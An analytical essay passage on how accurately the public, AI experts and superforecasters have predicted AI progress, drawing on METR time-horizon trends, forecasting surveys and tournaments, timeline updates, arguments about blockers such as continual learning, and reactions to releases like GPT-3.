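A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI's time horizon grew as fast on real work as on METR's tasks, it would stay 18 months behind, and the forecast dates would slip by that much. But Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-work time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. If so, the gap will keep widening, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast won't correct it.

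Four months of data from one company is a short record. Naam also discusses the objection that impossible tasks affect the 80% measure. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff gave to an AI were impossible, even a perfect AI would never reach 80%.

Other tests point to a real gap, though. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this task too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on it, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below the bar.

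### The 2022 tournament

Forecasting tournaments give some evidence on whether people who know the research predict better than people who don't. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of the tournament's 172.

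The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. One question was when an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems did so in July 2025. The specialists had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Three other questions concerned benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across all four questions, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

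The specialists may have done better because they expect more from technologies in their own field, rather than because they know the research. That optimism helps when a technology does well, but it made the specialists less accurate than the superforecasters about two climate technologies. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The true figure was $7.50. Specialists also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

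A sample of educated members of the public did much worse. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member at about the third percentile of the tournament. Following AI research can't explain the whole gap, because most questions were about other subjects and the superforecasters did well without being specialists. Practice at forecasting and willingness to look things up probably explain much of it.

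Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would have predicted AI benchmarks very poorly. Still, a member of the public who knew one recent trend and extended it might have matched many specialists, which makes following the research less demanding than it first appears.

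### The AI Digest survey and o3

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, shows how well people who follow the research more closely could predict progress over a shorter period. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and most of the forecasts were for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the results.

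The 421 respondents came mainly from the AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. Most (73%) said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though rarely more than five years of it.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
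| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents predicted large jumps on all five benchmarks, and their typical forecast was close on several of them. They were much worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory, putting revenue at about half its eventual level and public concern at more than three times its actual level. The revenue figure they saw was a few months out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

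Respondents were also too confident about revenue. The survey let them add a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did. On RE-Bench, 87% of the ranges contained the answer, so people had been slightly too cautious.

The nearly perfect forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was partly luck, because it pooled two groups that erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it had scored 24%, when the previous record was 2%. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 percentage points too low, and o3 had already passed it with a year to go. Among those who answered afterward, the median was about 10 points too high.

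The second group had good reason to raise its forecasts, but some of the overshoot came from relying on the 24% figure. OpenAI had measured that figure, while the final result came from Epoch AI's own tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%. Readers had no easy way to know that the two results were not comparable.

The o3 episode also shows how much people who follow the research depend on releases. They understood what 24% on FrontierMath meant, as few others would have, but until a company announced a new model, they had expected roughly a quarter of the progress that 2025 brought.

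### When AI will do eight-hour tasks

In late 2025 LEAP asked its panel how well the best AI would score on a benchmark of very hard programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the median forecast. GPT-5.2 did this by solving five of only 15 problems, so the leap was smaller than the percentages suggest.

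In its LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the longest METR 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026, and in what year an AI would reach eight hours. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Group | 80% time horizon by end of 2026 (median) | Year it reaches eight hours (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
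| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |

The three groups almost agreed about 2026. All expected the time horizon to at least double in about eight months. Reaching eight hours from there takes only another 1.2 to 1.4 doublings, yet the public allowed about ten years for it, which implies a doubling time of about seven years. The experts' answers imply about three years, and the superforecasters' perhaps one. The medians for the two questions may come from different people, but that can't easily explain such a sharp slowdown.

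So members of the public could give a sensible short-term forecast once someone had shown them the measure's current level, but they did not extend the trend beyond that. A person who hears that AI can do tasks that take people an hour and a half learns how far it has come. To predict a date, they also need to know the rate of progress and believe it will continue.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

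Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.37 doublings. At a doubling time of 3.6 to 4 months, AI would have reached eight hours in October 2026. The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra provides a check. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and at that ratio, Astra's 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of a little over seven hours. Naam's article includes a much higher estimate, 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, reconstructed from an index that combines many benchmarks.

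These are estimates, not METR measurements, but they all put AI close to or past the eight-hour mark. If they are right, the superforecasters' predictions were too late by at least a year, the experts' by about three years and the public's by about a decade. This order mostly fits the idea that information about AI improves forecasts, but the superforecasters, who are mostly not AI specialists, did better than the experts. In the 2022 tournament, the experts had done better than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks.

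### The same evidence and different dates

Forecasting benchmark results is only a step towards forecasting human-level AI, and people who agree about future benchmark results can disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive. AI researchers presumably follow the research more closely than anyone, but in the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving hardly moved until the 2023 survey. If their forecasts had responded smoothly to research progress, more of the change should have come before ChatGPT made AI famous.

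Half of the AI Digest's respondents expected HLMI by 2030, while the researchers surveyed about a year earlier had given 2047. Epoch AI quotes a definition that matches the researchers', but the AI Digest's own summary limits the question to cognitive tasks, which would make an earlier date more reasonable. The respondents were also readers of a website about AI progress, so many of them probably already expected it to be fast.

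LEAP's forecasts for AGI are later than the AI Digest's. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. LEAP defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition doesn't require robots, so a robotics requirement can't explain the later dates.

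According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, have very different timelines, partly because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a weaker guide to human-level AI than Lifland does. Two people who disagree in this way could predict next year's benchmark scores equally well.

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the five benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later, with no statistically significant difference. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was also unrelated to how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. A good record of predicting benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's timeline is right.

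The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has documented its reasoning unusually fully. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April Kokotajlo moved the median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from measurements that led Kokotajlo to shorten the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to four. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that such an AI would need from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

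A chart can't show what time horizon is required. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded in August that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough. They had begun to prefer measuring how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies.

Their forecasts changed sharply in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI might be responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

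All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their various methods give arrival dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

If something happens that a forecaster's model gave a 4% chance, the forecaster should revise the forecast a lot. The size of the revision therefore depends on whether the event really happened. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If it was 1.3, AI would have contributed a factor of only about 1.2. One of the group's calculations assumes that AI was already having that effect in May, so most of the surprise would disappear.

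The group's record is also evidence against a simple bias towards early dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later raised that figure to about 75%. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for that was late 2029, and it has since moved earlier. Dates that move in both directions as results arrive pass the drift test much more convincingly than dates that slip by a year every year, though two years of revisions are too few to show that the group revises by the right amount.

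### How many people follow the research

Very few members of the public do any of this. In GovAI's 2018 survey, just under a tenth of respondents had a degree in computer science or engineering. Most people with such degrees don't work on AI, but if one in five kept up with benchmark results, that would be about 2% of adults, plus a smaller number of enthusiasts without a technical degree. The true share could easily be several times lower, since the graduates' forecasts in that survey barely differed from everyone else's for the first two decades.

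The public's limited knowledge of much older results also suggests that few people follow AI research. Few of the British respondents who did not tick chess in the 2023 poll are likely to have known a FrontierMath score. Gallup's finding that about 0.6% of Americans named computers or technology as the biggest national problem is less useful, because whether people worry about AI does not show whether they follow it.

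Many more people hear about research through the news. Newsroom America covered METR's November update on the day METR published it, in an article summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Faisal's article for a Pakistani technology site followed two days later. Both articles correctly reported that models were improving quickly at tasks a computer can mark and did worse at tasks requiring judgement.

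But both articles also described METR's original chart as showing a doubling about every four months. ryan_greenblatt's long-run figure was 210 days, or seven months, and Cotra gave a doubling time of a little over six months for 2019 to 2025. Four months matches only the more recent trend. A reader of either article would think that AI had been improving at a steady rate, when it had sped up considerably. That change was among the most useful facts in the research for someone trying to form a timeline, and it was lost after one or two retellings.

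### When following the research works

Public predictions have been most accurate on questions that are close to what researchers measure and no more than a year or two away. To answer these, a person needs to start from a recent value, estimate the rate of progress honestly, extend the trend, and revise it when a new result arrives. They don't need to know how to build a model. The AI Digest's respondents did this fairly well, and LEAP's public panel managed to start from a recent value when the organisers supplied the numbers.

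It also requires measures that can still tell strong models apart. METR (2026) admitted in January that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. By spring it was warning that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, for which Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, that interval spans more than a year of progress. The November update adds longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human completion times are estimates. The update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) mentions the growing difficulty of measurement in its full title.

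Published measurements can also lag behind model releases. METR needs at least a week or two to test a model and skips some releases. When it updated its chart in May, it had no figures for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7.

The most important evidence may not be public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal information but kept the right to redact it. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and these were the biggest reason the AI Futures Project changed its dates. Even the AI Futures Project, which follows the research very closely, was then relying on METR's judgement of evidence it could not see.

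## Understanding what blocks progress

Someone can accept every benchmark trend and still expect human-level AI to come late, because they think there is an obstacle ahead that the trends don't show. They might expect AI to keep making things up, or never to learn on the job. Such a forecast can track progress well, since the forecaster has named in advance the developments that should change it. But it takes more knowledge than reading a chart, because the forecaster needs the right list of obstacles, a good estimate of when researchers will overcome each one, and a way to combine those estimates.

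### From a list of blockers to a date

Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI requires solving three remaining problems, and gives each a 70% chance of being solved by the end of 2035. If the problems are independent, so that learning about one doesn't change the odds for the others, the chance of solving all three by then is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If they will either all be solved or all remain, perhaps because a single discovery would solve them all, the chance is 70%.

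Most real lists probably lie in between. Suppose AI research is equally likely to go well, giving each blocker a 90% chance of being overcome, or badly, giving each a 50% chance. Each blocker still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of overcoming all three is ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.5³, or 43%. That chance could be below 34% only if overcoming one blocker made overcoming the others less likely, for example by drawing researchers away from them.

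To get a date, the forecaster also has to assume how each blocker's chance of falling builds up over time. The simplest assumption is that each blocker has the same chance of falling every year from the end of 2026. A blocker with a 70% chance of falling within nine years then has an even chance of falling by early 2032. If all three blockers fall at the same time, human-level AI also has an even chance of arriving by then. If they fall independently, the last has an even chance of falling only by late 2038. Two people who agree about each blocker could therefore have timelines more than six years apart because they disagree about how the blockers are related.

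Forecasters who disagree about how the blockers are related should also react differently to news. If researchers overcome one of the three blockers tomorrow, a forecaster who considers them independent should raise the chance of overcoming all three from 34% to 49%. One who thinks researchers will overcome either all of them or none should go from 70% to 100%. If the blockers are partly related, the chance rises from 43% to 61%, partly because one fewer remains and partly because overcoming it suggests that research is going well. People who treat related blockers as independent will therefore react too little to good news, even if they follow it closely.

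### A list of ten

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known attempt to build a timeline this way. It estimates the chance that AI will be doing nearly all valuable human work by 2043, at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for a contest whose judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%.

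| Step | Chance by 2043, given the other steps so far |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies develop cheap, good robots and build them in bulk | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
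| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning of danger | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product of the ten numbers is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They invite readers to substitute their own figures, and they predict that few will get above 10%.

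Critics replied that the steps are correlated. Better algorithms, cheaper computing and more chip factories each help bring about the others, so a world that achieves one will probably achieve the rest.

This reply gets the arithmetic wrong. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A, however closely the two are linked, and the same rule extends to ten steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant their percentages to be conditional in this way, and they report that their figure for chip and power production would have been substantially lower if they had not assumed the earlier steps had happened.

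The reply is more convincing as a reason to doubt that anyone can estimate such numbers. To judge the fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world that already has the algorithms, AI that learns faster than people, running costs below $25 an hour, and cheap robots. A chip factory in that world would in effect produce workers. Investors would have a very strong reason to build more of them, so 46% looks low. Such a world is hard to keep in mind, and a forecaster can easily end up estimating the chance for one closer to our own.

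The 16% for running costs has a similar weakness. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from the computing power of a human brain and allowed the computing power AGI requires to differ from it by a factor of 10,000 or more in either direction. But researchers discover algorithms largely by running them. If they have found the right ones by 2043, at least some laboratory can afford to run them, which rules out much of the expensive end of that range. A laboratory can pay far more than $25 an hour, so the step is still uncertain, but it should be more likely given the first step than without it.

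The list also contains five events that could slow progress and none that could speed it up. A war could destroy chip factories, but it could also start a crash programme to build AGI. One critic calculated the effect of adding three such boosts, each with a 5% chance of bringing AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise have missed the date. The total probability would rise from 0.4% to about 14%, or to about 3% if each boost had a 1% chance. These figures are as much guesswork as the originals, but they show how much the estimate depends on which events are on the list.

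A long list of steps also makes a forecast slow to respond to progress. If researchers announced the necessary algorithms tomorrow, the first step would rise to 100%, but the total would only go from 0.4% to 0.7%. If they also solved fast learning and running costs, the total would still reach only 10%. Someone who updated the steps one at a time could see most of the technical problem solved and still think AGI by 2043 was very unlikely. To avoid this, they would have to raise the probabilities of later steps whenever an earlier one succeeded.

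The blockers depend on the event being predicted. For AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defined it in spring 2026, robots aren't a blocker, and running costs matter much less because the definition allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour.

### Whether the public tells blockers apart

This route can inform members of the public only if they think some obstacles are harder than others. LEAP tested something close to this between 18 August and 15 September 2025. In an earlier round, it had asked its panel to describe AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words, and it sorted the answers into seven types. It then asked what share of its experts would agree, at the start of 2031, that each type was still serious. According to Murphy and colleagues, a limitation was "serious" if it still constrained AI's economic value or real-world impact.

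LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts' median forecast was lowest for a lack of long-term memory, at 20%. It was 30% for shallow reasoning and for poor collaboration between AI systems, and 35% for hallucination, or producing plausible but false statements. They expected more trouble from limited generalisation to unfamiliar tasks and from limited embodiment, which covers robotics, both at 50%. The highest figure, 55%, was for limited metacognition and continual learning, meaning that AI doesn't reliably detect its own mistakes, ask for help when needed, or keep gaining abilities after training.

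The public's medians for all seven limitations lay between 25% and 35%. As a group, the public barely distinguished the limitation that experts thought most likely to disappear from the one that experts thought most likely to remain.

These are forecasts of expert opinion, and experts have an advantage in guessing what their colleagues will think. Flat medians can also hide individual views. If half the public thought memory was the hardest problem and the other half thought robotics was, the medians could be much the same. Even then, the group would have had little information about which problem was harder.

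Giving similar answers is also reasonable if one can't tell the limitations apart. But when researchers solve one of them, someone who thinks all seven are equally hard can't know whether it was an easy obstacle or the hardest one, and so can't know how much to change the forecast.

The experts disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers on embodiment ran from 30% to 75%, a wider range than the gap between their medians for memory and metacognition. A member of the public who consulted only one expert could have come away with a very different view of robotics depending on which expert they asked.

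A German study found a milder version of the same difference. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things that AI might do or cause. Each person rated how likely 15 of these were within ten years. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.73, so they ranked the scenarios in a broadly similar order, but the public's averages were much closer together than the experts'.

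Part of that difference may be statistical noise. With 119 experts rating 15 scenarios each, a typical scenario got about 25 expert ratings, compared with about 230 from the public. Averages of 25 ratings scatter more by chance, which makes the experts seem to distinguish between scenarios more sharply than they do. This scatter also lowers the correlation between the two groups' ratings, so the true correlation was probably higher than 0.73.

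Most of the scenarios were consequences of AI rather than technical obstacles. The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity, make people lonely or escape human control. The experts thought it more likely that AI would improve health, favour certain groups of people and become humorous. The study therefore suggests that ordinary people have a reasonable sense of which consequences of AI are likely, but it provides little evidence about whether they know what blocks progress.

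People probably understand less when they aren't answering a survey that supplies definitions. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2022 Ipsos survey, which found that the public often lacks a clear picture of what AI can and can't do. They also cite 2023 Pew research in which only a small percentage of Americans could correctly identify AI in everyday situations. Recognising AI in everyday products is much easier than judging whether a new training method has solved continual learning. If only about 2% of adults follow benchmark results, probably well below 1% could make that judgement for themselves.

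Many more people have some idea of what machines lack, but often no laboratory result can show whether a machine has it. In 2023, for example, British respondents most often chose emotions as the sign of human-level AI.

### AI and the Millennium Prize problems

One question in the same LEAP survey, on whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, shows how accurate experts' own ideas about blockers were. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

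The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. According to LEAP, superforecasters, the public and every category of expert gave largely similar answers, so any advantage from understanding the obstacles was not visible in the median forecasts.

Some doubters on the panel relied on the historical record of one Millennium problem solved in 25 years. Others thought such problems needed deep new concepts that the current kind of AI could not produce, and several wanted "entirely new architectures". One mathematician compared the Millennium problems with those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where gifted teenagers spend an afternoon applying known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career and remain unsolved.

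Optimists mostly pointed to AI's gold-medal results at the Olympiad and its rising benchmark scores. They also cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. It later emerged that this was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One expert countered by quoting the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to contribute.

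On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The solution came about two months after the end of the range that DeepMind's head had given, and from a different company. OpenAI showed that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American judged that this solved the problem as written, but that some mathematicians might consider the force a loophole. On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force.

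On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Anthropic's model, Claude, with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Two organisations behind the checking software and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day.

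So AI has done what LEAP's panel thought unlikely before 2030. It is less certain that the answer to LEAP's question for 2027 will be "yes". Under the rules given by Murphy and colleagues, the answer is "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that an AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. To count the help as substantial, most of a panel of five specialists must agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution probably needed it.

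The Clay Mathematics Institute has so far been careful. It published its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) on 4 December, two weeks after Alpöge's announcement. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) summarises the institute's position that a computer's verification is not enough for the prize, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, a solution must also appear in an approved academic outlet and then withstand at least two years of scrutiny. The institute therefore can't award a prize for either proof before the end of 2027.

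But LEAP's rules require a report that somebody has found a solution, and don't mention the prize. The institute could report one next year. If it does, the panel of five would still have to judge how much the AI contributed. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's paper as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models, and Buckmaster insists that the key ideas belong to two mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. The answer for 2027 could go either way, but a "yes" for 2030 looks very likely.

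The doubters who relied on the two-year rule may turn out to be right about 2027, but for a reason that would have applied whatever AI could do. Those who said that AI needed a new architecture now look mistaken. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the full designs of their models, so a hidden change of architecture is possible. Even so, anyone outside the companies who waited to see a new architecture before revising their forecast would have waited too long.

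A 10% forecast isn't wrong merely because the event happened, since one in ten such events should. Solutions to two problems within three months aren't independent evidence against the forecasts, because both followed from the same rapid improvement in AI's mathematical ability. The experts' broad agreement is stronger evidence, since only the top tenth of them gave a chance of about 45% or more by 2027.

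The doubters often described the AI of 2025 accurately. One specialist wrote that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but that top mathematicians would find those results very easy. The doubters' mistake was to treat the limits of those systems as the limits of all systems of that type. The people who had extended the benchmark trend made better predictions without any theory of mathematical creativity.

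### Older claims about what AI could not do

One case is too few to condemn the method, and failed predictions are easy to collect because people enjoy repeating them. Claims made in advance, with a date attached, are a fairer test.

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* describes a 2017 panel of well-known AI researchers who were asked for the least impressive thing that AI would definitely not do within two years. Two answered. One named Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns readers need common sense to interpret. AI was then getting 50–60% of them right, and the panellist was confident it would not reach 80–90%. The other named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything.

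Both predictions came true, but a language model reached 90% on Winograd schemas in the summer of 2019, a few months after the two years were up. The dishwasher task remained unsolved much longer. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues still placed it in the future. In their slow-progress scenario, household robots can do it in some modern homes by 2030, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. The researchers had identified two real obstacles, but no one could have told from their answers that one would last several times as long as the other.

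Self-driving cars are a better example of how thinking about blockers can improve forecasts. In 2016, when several carmakers were promising cars that could drive themselves within a limited area by 2021, Allyn-Feuer predicted in print that they would miss the date because roads present a huge variety of rare situations. They did miss it, apart from a small service around Phoenix. By April 2025, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in such cars. Knowing the blocker had led to a good five-year forecast, but anyone who treated it as a permanent limit would have been wrong within a decade.

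Developers sometimes work around a real obstacle without removing it. GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of a word it produces. Dividing one number by another takes more computation the longer the numbers are, so for long enough numbers the model can't produce the answer in a single step. More training can't change this, because the limit comes from the model's design. But a model can write out its working, read it back and continue from there, as a person does on paper, with no fixed limit on the number of steps. The limit on a single step was therefore a poor guide to what the model could do over several.

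Anyone who uses a blocker in a forecast has to judge whether AI must overcome it or could work around it. That requires knowing how the systems work and imagining how else they might work. Few people outside the field know how the systems work, and LEAP's results on mathematics suggest that even specialists are bad at imagining alternatives.

Overcoming an impressive obstacle can also mislead people in the other direction. Many people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level, but Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov without it. Similarly, a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be unable to do almost all economically relevant tasks. If human-level AI never required overcoming the obstacle, or if it was only one of many, overcoming it justifies a much smaller change of forecast than the headlines suggest.

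### Continual learning

The strongest candidate for a blocker that still holds is that language models don't become more skilled through work as people do. LEAP's experts gave this blocker the highest figure. After training a model, its developer normally fixes its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The model can use whatever text it has in front of it, but a month of work at a company doesn't improve its skills as it would a new employee's. Many of the forecasters considered this the core unsolved limitation, according to LEAP. One wrote that they had no idea how to solve it with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much recent progress.

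Critics of short timelines illustrate the point with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. It beat strong players, but its skills were fixed. The critics expect that a good human player who played it a hundred times in a month would learn its habits and come out ahead. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* adds that AI can't learn from video in anything like the way language models learn from text. The post maintains that this isn't for lack of computing power or data. If so, scaling up won't fix it.

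Most benchmarks can't detect this blocker, which makes it a particular problem for anyone who relies on benchmark trends. An AI could improve for years on self-contained tasks like METR's without getting better at learning a job. Naam found a gap between METR's estimates and real work, as one would expect if this were happening. But the gap has other possible explanations, so it supports the argument only weakly.

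Predictions that continual learning would be solved quickly have had mixed results at best. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecaster who gave about a 75% chance that, before February 2026, a small model would match GPT-4 while constantly learning and updating its weights. No such model had come into wide use by then. *Roadmap to AGI*, an unsigned web page, attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the forecast that continual learning would be "satisfactorily addressed in 2026". Whether that has come true depends on what counts as satisfactory, so it is hard for an outsider to learn anything from the forecast.

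The history of GPT-3's arithmetic suggests how developers might get around the problem. A model can keep notes on its work and reread them, and its developer can train a new version every few months on what earlier versions did. LEAP's experts already considered long-term memory the limitation most likely to be solved. Once one copy of a model has learned a skill through training, every other copy can have it too, which is an advantage over human employees such as doctors, who each need years of training.

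How much the lack of continual learning holds AI back depends on how much of a job is never written down. If notes can capture most of what an employee learns in a year, it is hardly a blocker. Otherwise, AI might do well on every written test and still disappoint employers. Experts disagree about this, and members of the public have little to go on except their own experience of learning a job.

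Continual learning also affects how forecasters should combine the other blockers. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research in 2027. If it does, the same automated researchers could work on robotics, generalisation and the other blockers at once. The blockers would then tend to be solved around the same time, and a forecaster who treated them as independent would predict too late a date. But AI that can't learn from months of its own experiments might be unable to replace the best researchers, in which case the lack of continual learning would delay progress on the others.

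## Reacting to a release: GPT-3 in 2020

Reacting to a release takes far less knowledge than reading a chart of time horizons or judging a blocker. Anyone can read a machine-written story and conclude that machines have improved. GPT-3 is a good case because many people wrote down at the time what they thought it meant, and because Metaculus users had begun predicting a date for general AI a few months earlier.

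### What OpenAI released and to whom

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. On 11 June, OpenAI (2020) announced an interface that let approved users send text to the model over the internet and get back a continuation. The model stayed on the company's computers. OpenAI said that selling access would help pay for its research, that few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and that it could cut off people who misused it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), the interface began as a free two-month private trial.

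GPT-3 became famous only in mid-July, when selected users started posting what they had made with it. *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, an article in MIT Technology Review, describes several examples. Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist, used it to produce songs, short stories and technical manuals. The artist Mario Klingemann gave it a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and got a pastiche about Londoners' fondness for Twitter. Sharif Shameem, a web developer, typed requests such as "a button that looks like a watermelon" and got the code for a web page. John Carmack, a well-known games programmer, wrote of "a slight shiver" at the discovery that GPT-3 could "sort of write code".

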